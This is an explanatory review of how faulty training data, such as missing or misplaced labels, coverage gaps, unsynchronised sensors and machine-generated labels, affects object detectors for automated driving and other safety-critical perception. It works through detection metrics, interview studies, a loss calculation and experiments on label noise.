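# Training-data quality as a cause of generalisation failure and safety-critical error in perception models

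## What perception models learn from and how their training data can be faulty

A perception model is a trained program that finds, classifies or outlines objects in sensor data. Carmakers use such models to locate pedestrians and vehicles in camera, radar and lidar recordings (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), and hospitals use them to mark suspect regions in medical images. Developers collect examples and have people or programs label what each one contains. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model until its output resembles the labels, so nobody writes the recognition rules by hand. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that the training data thus takes the place of the detailed specification in ordinary software. A fault in the data can therefore become a fault in the model's behaviour, though researchers disagree about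 how often this happens and how often the result is dangerous.

### From the street to a labelled box

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded *nuScenes*, a widely used public driving dataset, in Boston and Singapore. Their cars carried six cameras, five radars and a roof-mounted lidar that spun 20 times a second. Each camera took its picture as the lidar's laser beam swept past the centre of its field of view, so the photograph and the laser points showed nearly the same moment. The cameras took only 12 pictures a second, so some turns of the lidar have no matching photograph. Twice a second the team took a keyframe, a matched set of images, laser points and radar returns, and annotators marked the objects of 23 classes in it.

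Such a mark is called an annotation, or label. In nuScenes, each label records the object's class, attributes such as pose, and a three-dimensional box with a position, size and heading. Labels for flat images are simpler. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) represents each one as five values: the two coordinates of the box's centre, its width, its height and the object's class.

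Training and testing treat these labels as the ground truth, whether or not they are correct. Even a careful team has to decide which objects to label. Caesar and colleagues labelled an object if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. The annotation policy of *4DLidarOpen* (2026), a newer lidar dataset, covers objects within 150 metres, including some in the car's own lane that show up as only five laser points. The limit is sensible, but a pedestrian at 160 metres gets no box, and unless the developers also cut the laser scan off at 150 metres, the model trains on her as background.

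According to *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues, 2026), programs now label the very large datasets used for training, because human labelling at that scale costs too much, while people check the smaller datasets used for evaluation. If the labelling program overlooks an object, that object is missing from the training labels. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) notes that human reviewers are slow to find such errors because the errors are unpredictable.

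### From labelled boxes to a braking decision

During training, the model receives an image and proposes boxes. A formula called the loss measures how far these proposals differ from the labels, with one part for the class and another for the position of the box. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Because the loss compares the proposals with the labels and not with the actual street, it rises if the model finds a pedestrian the annotator overlooked.

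The trained object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Other software tracks the remaining boxes from image to image, checks whether they are plausible, and decides whether to brake.

Missed detections and false positives, in which the model reports an object that is not there, both matter in automatic emergency braking, where a system detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes by itself. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, requires these systems to work for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h, and the car must stop short of a test mannequin. A missed detection can make the car fail this test. The standard also includes a false-activation test, which uses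 a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches. The system may not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking in this test, and a false positive can make it do so.

Carmakers were to comply with the US automatic emergency braking mandate by September 2029. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving that date to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The scarcity of night scenes in many training datasets may contribute to the low-light failures, but whole-car tests cannot establish this because the camera, the threshold and the brakes also affect the result.

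### Counting a detector's mistakes

Testers usually count a detector's box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled box passes a threshold, commonly 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detected box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000. The IoU is 0.6, so the detection counts as correct. A shift of 20 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.33, and testers then count two errors, a false positive for the detected box and a miss for the pedestrian.

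Now take a test set with 100 labelled pedestrians. The detector reports 100 boxes, of which 90 match a pedestrian and 10 match nothing. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that it found, 90 out of 100. Precision is the share of its reports that were right, 90 out of 90 + 10. Both are 90% here, but they part company as soon as someone moves the confidence threshold, as in this invented example:

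| Confidence threshold | Found | Missed | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 2 | 70% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 64 | 96% | 60% |

Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. As Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) explain in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, it is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the confidence threshold varies. The COCO image benchmark's version, the main measure in *The Big Data Myth* (2023), also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU for nuScenes because a pedestrian seen from above covers so little ground that a small error in position can leave no overlap. They instead count a match when the predicted and true centres lie within a set distance, from half a metre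 to four metres.

AP is convenient for ranking detectors but a poor guide to safety. A car uses a single confidence threshold, and two detectors with the same AP can perform quite differently at that threshold. AP also gives a pedestrian on the far pavement the same weight as one directly in front of the car. Because it depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, AP does not measure calibration, which is how well the detector's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

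### How the data can be faulty

A data defect is any fault in a dataset relative to its intended use. The most familiar kind is the label error. Schubert and colleagues distinguish missing labels, labels with the wrong class, misplaced bounding boxes, and spurious boxes that enclose only background. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) uses the same four types and gives a different repair for each: add the missing box, change its class, move it, or delete it.

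Different labelling errors affect training in different ways. A missing label penalises the model for detecting a real object, and a spurious label penalises it for detecting nothing on an empty stretch of road. If an annotator marks a cyclist as a pedestrian, the model still learns the right position, but later software may predict the wrong movement. Errors in box placement may partly cancel out over thousands of examples if the boxes scatter evenly around the true outline, but not if they are always too small. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts and sorted their complaints into 18 types of error. They quote one expert who warned annotators about making boxes too small, because underestimating an object's size causes trouble in collision avoidance.

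A dataset whose labels are all correct can still be unfit because of coverage gaps, which are conditions or kinds of object that will occur in use but are missing or rare in the training data. In discussing ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI safety in road vehicles, Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a dataset without night images, which is incomplete if the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work) includes night. Such gaps often come from selection bias. Test cars go out in good weather, and one person interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that most datasets show sunny conditions. Caesar and colleagues chose their routes and scenes for variety, but only 11.6% of their keyframes show night and 19.4% show rain. Their most common class has 10,000 times as many labels as their rarest.

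Selecting images for clean labels can also reduce coverage. Schubert and colleagues kept only daytime images in clear weather to get the best possible labels from the driving dataset BDD100k. This did no harm in their experiment, which needed a clean baseline into which they could insert errors on purpose. But a developer who dropped hard-to-label images from a training set for the same reason would leave gaps in its coverage.

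Sensors can also disagree with each other. Sensor calibration (as distinct from confidence calibration) means knowing exactly where each sensor sits and points; synchronisation means knowing when each one measured. The nuScenes lidar takes a twentieth of a second to turn once, during which a car at 50 km/h moves about 0.7 metres. Triggering the cameras from the lidar keeps the two synchronised. The radars run independently, 13 times a second and in no constant order, which leaves them slightly out of step. *Velocity Driven Vision* (2024) explains this offset and also examines delays of more than half a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second. When sensors are misaligned like this, a box that fits the lidar points perfectly can enclose an empty patch of the camera image, so the same label is correct for the lidar but wrong for the camera. Schwarzkopf and colleagues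 consider calibration and synchronisation often overlooked, though both often determine whether data can support demanding tasks.

### Why a test score can hide a defect

Developers divide their labelled data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for comparing settings during development, and a test set for a final measurement. That measurement is only useful if the test set is independent of the training set. Abbaspour and colleagues list common violations, such as putting neighbouring frames of one video into both sets, or recording all the data on the same city streets. The test set then contains near-copies of the training data, and the model's score comes out too high.

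Training and test sets often share a defect because the same team labelled both under the same instructions, and keeping the sets apart does not help against it. Suppose 125 pedestrians are visible in the test images, but the annotators skipped the 25 most distant ones, as they did in the training images. The detector from the earlier count finds 90 of the 100 labelled pedestrians and none of the 25 unlabelled ones. Its reported recall is 90%, but its real recall is 90 out of 125, or 72%.

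If a developer improves the detector so that it also finds 20 of the distant pedestrians, real recall rises to 88%. But those 20 have no labels, so the scoring software counts them as false positives, and reported precision falls from 90% to 75%. A developer who trusts the score would keep the worse detector. A coverage gap is even harder to notice, because a test set without night images cannot record any failures at night.

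In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled the driving dataset KITTI and scored existing detectors against both sets of labels. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original labels, had an average precision (AP) of 78.5 on the original labels and 27.3 on the new ones. Missing labels account for only part of that drop, because the new labels also count objects in "don't care" regions, which the original annotations had excluded.

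### From data to harm

Showing that faulty data caused a crash requires separate evidence that the data caused an error in the model, that the error affected the system around the model, and that the system's behaviour led to the harm.

The first link holds only if the defect changed the perception model's output. In Burton's causal model, limits in the training data and limits in the perception model's architecture are separate possible causes of the same weakness, which stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. A missed pedestrian alone is therefore not enough to tell which cause was responsible.

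Second, the wrong output must get past the rest of the system. Burton counts a failure as safety-related only when later processing does not compensate for the model's error well enough to prevent an unsafe action. This depends heavily on how long the error lasts. A car at 50 km/h with a camera that takes 12 images a second moves about 1.2 metres between images, so missing a pedestrian in one image matters little, but the car travels 28 metres during two seconds of misses. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines dangerous errors as patterns over time, for example misses within 20 metres of the car in at least 30% of the moments of a drive. A coverage gap is probably more likely to cause repeated misses than a few stray label errors, because the same unfamiliar figure appears in image after image.

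Finally, whether a detection error causes harm depends on the traffic situation. Salay and colleagues point out that a missed vehicle may be hazardous close by and harmless far away. In their main example, a car is waiting to turn left, its detector misses an oncoming vehicle over several images, and the car pulls out. They collide only if the other driver cannot stop. Salay and colleagues also criticise an earlier safety argument whose sample claims were a crash rate per million miles and a detector that identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, because it did not show how the detection rate relates to the crash rate.

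Four views of where the main trouble lies compete in this literature:

- Data defects are the root cause, and even a small annotation error can grow into unsafe behaviour on its way through development.
- Detectors tolerate most faults in their labels and lose little performance to them.
- Models fail even when every label is correct, because of how they learn and what their architecture can represent.
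- System design decides whether a perception error does any harm, whatever caused the error.

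## The case that data defects cause failures in use

On the view that data defects are the root cause, a small fault enters when someone collects or labels the data, nobody notices it, and each later stage of development builds on it until the model fails in use. As Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) put it in *RE for AI in Practice*, "Every annotation error ripples downstream." Support comes partly from interviews with people who build such systems and partly from the mathematics of training, which shows how a missing label can lead a model to miss a pedestrian.

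### Data cascades

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries. Most worked in fields where errors can harm people, such as cancer diagnosis and road safety. The team defined "data cascades" as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". Of the 53 practitioners, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one, and 24 (45.3%) reported two or more in a single project. People hurry through data work because doing it carefully brings little recognition, while new models bring publications and jobs.

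The team found four triggers:

| Trigger | Practitioners who reported it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A physical world messier than the training data | 29 (54.7%) | Weather shifts a roadside camera, and the model stops detecting traffic violations |
| Too little knowledge of the field of application | 23 (43.4%) | A model predicts poaching sites from records that lack most of the attacks |
| Conflicting incentives | 17 (32.1%) | Field staff leave a GPS app recording once an hour instead of every five minutes |
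| Poor documentation between organisations | 11 (20.8%) | Collaborators change a data format, and four months of medical robotics data become useless |

Cascades of the first kind took longest to show, sometimes two to three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. In one case, developers trained models for eye disease on clean images to get high scores. Once in use, the models missed the disease when an image had small specks of dust on it. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) explains that often no clear indicator or metric reveals such a problem while it builds up. Practitioners relied instead on the accuracy of the whole system, but a model can score very well on a narrow dataset and still fail outside it.

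These cases support the broad claim that data defects cause failures in use better than a narrower one about wrong labels. The eye images were probably labelled correctly but had a coverage gap. When the wind turns a camera, the training data may not be at fault, since the pictures change after the model is finished. A few teams added noisy images to their training data on purpose, and one practitioner said that this made the model more robust.

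The 92% is a share of the people interviewed, not of projects or failures. In interviews of about 75 minutes, the researchers asked about data quality and its effects, so practitioners had little reason to mention faulty labels that never caused trouble. Some of the cascades led to wasted months or an abandoned project rather than a dangerous error. Only four of the 53 practitioners worked in public safety, a category that covers self-driving cars, landslide detection and traffic violations.

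### Requirements lost between carmaker, supplier and annotator

The interviews that Saeeda and colleagues conducted with 20 experts are closer to automated driving. The experts worked at six companies and four research institutes, and the companies covered the supply chain from a carmaker down to an annotation firm. The researchers began with 64 candidate problems, dropped those that came up three times or fewer, and sorted the remaining 18 under three headings:

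- Completeness (six types) includes missing rare cases, one-sided selection of scenes, and badly synchronised sensors.
- Accuracy (five types) includes wrong classes, badly drawn boxes, and labels that are too coarse or too fine for the task.
- Consistency (seven types) includes disagreement between annotators, ambiguous instructions, and information lost in hand-offs.

Because of these hand-offs, even careful annotators can produce bad labels. A carmaker decides what its system must recognise, but it may not pass those requirements directly to the supplier. One researcher told the team that "by the time they reach annotators, the instructions are incomplete or altered." Another expert described a project with a list of object classes from the United States that did not include trams. An annotator using that list would have to label a tram as something else or leave it out. Annotators often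 do not know what the labels are for, and several experts complained that there was no feedback loop for reporting recurring mistakes to whoever wrote the instructions. Without that feedback, the same mistakes repeat across the dataset.

The companion study, *RE for AI in Practice*, examines annotation requirements, the written rules for what to label and how. It finds five difficulties: rare cases, ambiguous rules, rules that change midway, rules that differ between teams, and too little money and time. If the rules do not say whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, for example, each annotator decides alone. Some teams had cut their manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5% to save time, and one interviewee said that repairing budget-driven errors cost three times as much as labelling properly would have. Another said, "Saved annotation days cost us months in model debugging."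 The closest the study comes to reporting a specific perception failure is a remark that an annotation tool without 3D features led to errors about the drivable area during vehicle tests.

To link requirements and data quality to system performance, the companion study relies on three interviewees' statements that clear rules give good labels, vague ones cause rework, and poor ones hurt the model. These statements are too weak to "establish a causal link", as the study says its experts' insights do. Neither study corrected a set of labels and measured the effect on a detector. One interviewee's team could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. The two papers list the same 20 experts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Three of those experts work for the annotation firm, which has a commercial interest in good labels being seen as important.

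Saeeda and colleagues are more cautious in the paper on the 18 error types. They write that even minor annotation errors can cascade into unsafe behaviour, but also that the impact on system performance "remains insufficiently understood", and they ask for quantitative studies that relate particular errors to model performance. Their interviews are good evidence that these errors are familiar in the industry and take up a lot of engineers' time, but they can't be used to estimate how many missed pedestrians the errors cause.

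### How a missing label becomes a missed pedestrian

A detector trains on many candidate regions of each image. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) describes the usual rule, which counts a region as an object if it overlaps a labelled box by more than a set threshold, such as 0.5, and as background otherwise. A pedestrian without a box therefore becomes a training example of background, which *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) calls "false-negative supervision".

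Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, removed 10% of the labels from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested the detector on each image just before and just after it trained on that image. The detector often found the unlabelled objects beforehand, because it had learned from other photographs what a chair or a monitor looks like. Training on the image made it less likely to find them, but by the next pass through the data it had learned them again. In one photograph where only the sofa was labelled, the detector kept finding the sofa, while two monitors and a chair were "repeatedly found and then suppressed".

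The labelled examples push the score up and the unlabelled ones push it down. A short calculation shows where the score settles under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Suppose that a share *c* of distant pedestrians have boxes, and that the detector cannot tell those who have one from those who do not, so it gives them all the same score *p*. The average loss is

L(p) = −c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p).

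The first term penalises a low score on labelled pedestrians, and the second penalises a high score on unlabelled ones. The loss is lowest where these effects balance, at c/p = (1 − c)/(1 − p), which gives p = c. The score that minimises the loss for this type of object is therefore the share of its instances that annotators labelled.

If annotators skipped 60% of distant pedestrians, the detector's confidence score for them tends to 0.4. A detector that scored them all at 0.9 would be right about every one, but its average loss would be 1.42 instead of 0.67, so training moves it away from the correct answer. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the software discards all distant pedestrians, although annotators labelled 40% of them. If annotators had skipped only 45%, the score would tend to 0.55 and the software would keep them all. In this simple model, a modest change in the labels can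 determine whether a whole group of people is detected.

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of learning from incomplete labels, gives the general rule that the learned score equals the true probability multiplied by the share of positives that are labelled. If labels are missing at random, every score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking of the detections stays the same. A developer who knew that 60% of all labels were missing could lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 and recover the same detections.

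But labels are rarely missing at random. Bekker and Davis describe many settings in which less typical-looking examples are also less likely to be labelled. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label* (2025) creates a similar pattern in its experiments by removing narrower pedestrian boxes more often than wide ones. Suppose annotators label 95% of nearby pedestrians and 40% of distant ones. A model that learns these labelling rates would give a nearby shape with a 50% chance of being a pedestrian a score of 0.475, but an unmistakable distant pedestrian only 0.40. A threshold low enough to detect the distant pedestrian would also accept the doubtful shape, so the developer can no longer correct for the missing labels with a single threshold.

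### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the detector cannot distinguish labelled pedestrians from unlabelled ones. If the annotators skipped everyone below a certain height in the image, the detector can learn that rule. Its scores for small figures will then fall towards 0 instead of 0.4, and it will miss those pedestrians at any sensible threshold.

It also assumes that every unlabelled pedestrian lowers the detector's score, which is often untrue. Annotators can mark an ignore region, such as a distant crowd, and developers can exclude it from the loss. If all the unlabelled pedestrians are in ignore regions, none of them lowers the score. Detectors also train on only a sample of the background. If the sample included just a third of the unlabelled pedestrians, there would be 20 of them for every 40 labelled ones, and the score would tend to 0.67, well above the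 threshold.

How much sampling protects a detector from missing labels depends on the detector's design. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify them. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* argues that the first stage is fairly safe, because it draws perhaps 128 background regions from hundreds of thousands and rarely hits an unlabelled object. In the second stage, the candidates cluster on things that look like objects, so they are much more likely to include unlabelled pedestrians. However, Yang and colleagues improved detection by changing the loss in the first stage alone, so missing labels probably do some harm there too.

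Many detectors replace cross-entropy with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that the score minimising expected focal loss generally differs from the true probability, although the most probable class still gets the highest score. With a focusing exponent of 2 and no extra class weights, the minimising score for the pedestrians with 40% of their labels is about 0.46, which is closer to the threshold but still below it.

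However, focal loss may worsen the effect of missing labels during training. If the detector confidently recognises an unlabelled pedestrian, the loss treats this as a serious error on hard background and gives it nearly full weight, while thousands of easy patches of road get almost none. *S²Teacher* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes ignoring such suspicious regions. *LLM-Assisted Semantic Guidance for Sparsely Annotated Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) reduces their weight instead, and considers one-stage detectors, which have no separate proposal step, especially vulnerable to missing labels. Both remedies require some care because some high-scoring background really is background, and a detector that never learns from it will produce more false positives.

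The 0.5 threshold is only a convention. A developer can choose 0.3 and keep the pedestrians who score 0.4, though this produces more false positives elsewhere. But if the validation images lack the same labels, the lower threshold looks worse than it is, and the developer may well reject it.

So 0.4 is not a forecast for any particular detector, but the underlying effect does occur in practice. When Yang and colleagues held the number of labelled objects constant, a detector trained on fewer images with complete labels did better than one trained on more images with partial labels. Missing labels therefore do harm beyond reducing the number of examples, probably because training penalises the detector for finding unlabelled objects.

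### Misplaced and spurious boxes

Because of the overlap rule, a misplaced box can have the same effect as a missing one. If the label of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide sits 20 pixels too far to the right, its IoU with the correct box is 0.33. A region that fits her exactly then counts as background in training, and a region that contains half of her and a strip of empty pavement counts as a pedestrian. If the shift is small enough that the exact region stays above the threshold, the error affects only where the detector draws its box.

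For spurious boxes, the calculation is reversed. If annotators mistakenly label 5% of lamp posts as pedestrians, the score for lamp posts tends to 0.05 and the threshold removes them. With a threshold of 0.5, false positives would appear only if the same mistake occurred on more than half of the objects that look alike. A labelling program can repeat a mistake that consistently, but tired annotators seldom will.

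In a lidar point cloud, a pole or a sign can look much like a person. *Learning Adaptive Pseudo-Label Selection for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that most of a model's "pedestrian" detections with scores above 0.8 were misclassifications. Another model trained with such predictions as labels learns to make the same mistakes. Earlier projects limited the damage by keeping a fixed ratio, such as one to one, of human-labelled to automatically labelled data.

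### Errors that pass from one model to the next

Automatic labelling is attractive because it is cheap. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, estimated that an annotation service would charge about $124,000 to draw the 3.4 million boxes in four public datasets. A program could label the same images in a little over an hour for $1.18. The researchers, all at the data-tools company Voxel51, consider automatic labelling a viable alternative to human labelling in many settings.

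Their own comparison suggests that driving is one of the harder settings. They measured agreement with human labels by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when the two sets of labels match. The best program scored 0.785 on ordinary web images but only 0.499 on the driving images of BDD100k. Human annotators' mistakes may explain some of the disagreement, but the researchers also point out that street scenes differ from the images the labelling programs were trained on. A coverage gap in one model's training data can therefore cause missing labels in the next model's.

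A high confidence threshold adds to the problem. Developers want to keep only the labels that the program scores highly, but Griffin and colleagues warn that this leaves too many objects unlabelled. *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes the same loss in systems where a "teacher" model labels images for a "student". The teacher may locate a real object but give it a low score, and the software then discards the label, so the student never learns from it. If the teacher gives low scores to people in dark clothing at night, hardly any of them will have labels, and the student's score for them will tend towards zero. People who check the labels may miss this. One expert in the study by Saeeda and colleagues had seen annotators trust the tool's output too much.

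Labelling software can also pass on errors of position. To place a 3D box from a single camera image, software has to estimate how far away the object is, and many labelling tools take that estimate from a large pretrained depth model. *RefineAny3D* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that one of the best such models was less accurate on individual objects than a strong detector's own estimates. The paper describes the depth model's bias as "inherited by every downstream pipeline" that builds on it. Replacing the detector's distances with the depth model's lowered average precision for 3D boxes by 3.68 points on Omni3D, a benchmark that combines six datasets. Using the true distances raised it by 29.92 points. This comparison shows how much a 3D box depends on the distance estimate, but it did not involve training a second model on the faulty boxes, so it does not measure how much of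 the error such a model would inherit.

Automatic labels can still be much better than having no labels from a new platform. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) further trained four detectors, originally trained on data from cars, on automatic labels from a bicycle's lidar, with no manually labelled training data from the bicycle. All four improved, by up to 23.4 points of average precision across the classes, with the largest gains for pedestrians and cyclists. The labels helped despite any errors in them, because the detectors had never trained on data from a bicycle.

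## The case that detectors tolerate faulty labels

The bicycle detectors improved even though a program had generated all their new labels. People who think detectors tolerate faulty labels would expect this. They argue that a large model trained on very many examples averages out the labelling errors, so a developer with a fixed budget should usually buy more data rather than cleaner data. The argument has a short proof for one kind of error.

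### Why random errors cancel

Take a classifier that sorts images into K classes. Suppose that a share ε of the labels is wrong and that the errors fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes. Of the images that really show a bus, a share 1 − ε has the label "bus", and each wrong class gets ε/(K − 1). "Bus" stays the most frequent label as long as

1 − ε > ε/(K − 1), which is the same as ε < (K − 1)/K.

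With ten classes, half of all labels wrong and the errors spread evenly, 50% of the bus images still have the right label, while each of the nine other classes gets about 5.6%. The right label is nine times as common as any other, and it remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. That limit is 99.9% with 1,000 classes but only 50% with two.

A model trained with cross-entropy tends to give each class a score equal to its share of the labels, as in the calculation for missing pedestrians. This classifier would score a bus at 0.5 for "bus" and 0.056 for each other class. It would always pick the right class, but with half the confidence it should have. The low confidence does no harm if the software takes the top class, but it can cause harm if the software discards low scores.

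The amount of data matters because the correct label's lead over each wrong one has to be larger than the variation expected from chance. Suppose 89% of the labels are wrong, just under the limit for ten classes. Among 101 labels for similar images, about 11 are right and each wrong class gets about 10, so the lead is one label, while chance typically shifts it by about five. Among 10,100 labels, the lead is 100 and chance shifts it by about 46. The lead grows in proportion to the amount of data, but the chance variation grows only with its square root, so a large enough dataset makes even a tiny lead detectable.

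### Averaging and memorising

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how far this goes by adding more and more randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network still got over 90% of the test digits right with 100 random labels for every correct one, the 11-to-10 lead just described. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with five random labels per correct one, the network's top five guesses included the right class for over 70% of images.

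They attribute this tolerance to averaging during training. After each batch of images, the optimiser adjusts the network using the average of the corrections computed from the individual examples. Corrections from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels point the same way. Larger batches should then make the network more robust, and did so in their tests.

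More data can make up for bad labels, but the amount needed grows with their share. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50, for a total of 510,000 labelled examples. Rolnick and colleagues also note that, for the same quantity of data, clean labels always did better than noisy ones.

An experiment from the previous year seems to contradict all this, because the networks memorised wrong labels and did not appear to average them out. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Several standard networks learned these labels perfectly or almost perfectly, then scored about 10% on the test images, no better than guessing. One network learned 95% of more than a million random ImageNet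 labels. When the team randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted them all, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random ones.

The timing of memorisation resolves much of the conflict. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on data in which between 20% and 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, and then declined. The network learns patterns that many images share before it learns individual wrong labels. According to both Rolnick and colleagues and the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), this happens because the corrections from wrongly labelled examples counteract one another early in training.

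A developer can exploit this order by stopping training at the peak, which is called early stopping. This method requires a validation set with labels good enough to show where the peak is. In experiments by Arpit and colleagues, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also slowed memorisation with little loss of performance on real data.

Dataset size accounts for more of the difference. Memorising takes longer as the number of examples grows, and at some point the network can no longer memorise them all. The two teams also added their errors differently. Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels, so each error left fewer correct examples to learn from, whereas Rolnick and colleagues added noisy examples and left the correct ones in place. In most of their runs, the same image appeared many times with contradictory labels, which left no single wrong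 answer to memorise. Performance was essentially the same when they drew the noisy examples from fresh MNIST images instead, so this repetition does not seem to explain the whole result.

Memorising faulty labels may also do less damage than expected. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks trained on entirely random labels still learned useful visual features when training included randomly altered copies of each image. Only the last layers memorised the random labels.

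### Machine-made labels against human ones

These experiments used small pictures and artificial errors. Automatic labelling is a more realistic test, because labelling programs make real mistakes in large numbers. Griffin and colleagues trained the same detectors once on human labels and once on labels from vision-language models, which find objects named in a text prompt. They then scored both against human labels, using average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

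| Dataset | Trained on human labels | Trained on machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| VOC (web images) | 81.7 | 76.8 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 58.8 | 53.8 |
| BDD100k (driving) | 43.4 | 29.8 |

On the first two datasets the loss is about five points, and a bigger detector more than offsets it. A detector with 9.5 million parameters trained on machine labels beat one with 2.6 million trained on human labels. Since machine labels cost almost nothing, a developer can spend the savings on the bigger model.

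In the same comparison, the detectors tolerated surplus boxes better than missing ones. With the labelling program's confidence threshold at 0.2, only about 60% of its boxes on VOC matched a human label, but they covered 89% of the labelled objects. At 0.8, 94% of the boxes matched, but they covered only 56% of the objects. The first set had roughly 24,000 surplus boxes and the second was missing roughly 18,000, yet the small detector scored 71.5 after training on the first and 61.2 after training on the second. Some of the surplus boxes marked real objects that the human annotators had overlooked, so the first set was more accurate than the 60% figure suggests. In general, the recall of the machine labels was the best single predictor of how well the detector did.

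On the driving images, detectors did not tolerate faulty labels for some classes. Detectors trained on human labels had an average precision of 31.3 for riders and 32.0 for motorcycles. With machine labels, neither class got above 4.4 in any of the configurations that Griffin and colleagues compared class by class. Some of the labelling programs had left all the riders unlabelled, so there were no correct rider labels to offset the error. The programs may have missed the riders because "rider" is an ambiguous prompt, and the team thinks more descriptive class names would help.

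On ordinary photographs, a detector trained with a small amount of human labelling can perform almost as well as one trained on fully manual labels. In *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation*, Klees, Heller and Rottmann (2026) used a vision-language model to propose boxes and linked each proposed object to others that look similar. When a person labels one object, or marks it as background, the label spreads along the links, and each object receives a weighted average of the labels that reach it. On COCO, a detector trained on these labels reached an average precision of 40.5, compared with 40.9 for fully manual labels, at 1% of the labelling cost. The method averages the labels before training, and it depends on similar-looking objects belonging to the same class.

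The largest projects use more machine labels than human annotators could produce. For *SAM 3* (2025), a Meta model that outlines every object matching a short phrase, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues assembled 52 million high-quality outlines and another 1.4 billion that programs produced without human involvement. The model scored 48.8 on LVIS, a benchmark with over a thousand classes, where the previous best was 38.5. This is good evidence that machine labels can support a very strong model, but weaker evidence that errors in the labels don't matter, because the team put so much work into catching them.

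That work used one program to check whether each outline was good and another to check whether the outlines covered every matching object in the image. Both were trained on human decisions. On new kinds of images, the first worked without further training, but the second needed more human examples. Checking existing labels therefore seems to transfer more easily than detecting missing ones, which is a drawback for driving data, where the problem is often a missing label.

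Other developers do most of their training without labels. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on images alone. A detector built on the frozen model scored 66.1 on COCO, better than specialised systems. The detector still learns from labelled boxes, but errors in those labels cannot distort the frozen model's visual features. The result does not show that uncurated data is good enough, because the team automatically selected its images from a large unlabelled pool and added some of ImageNet.

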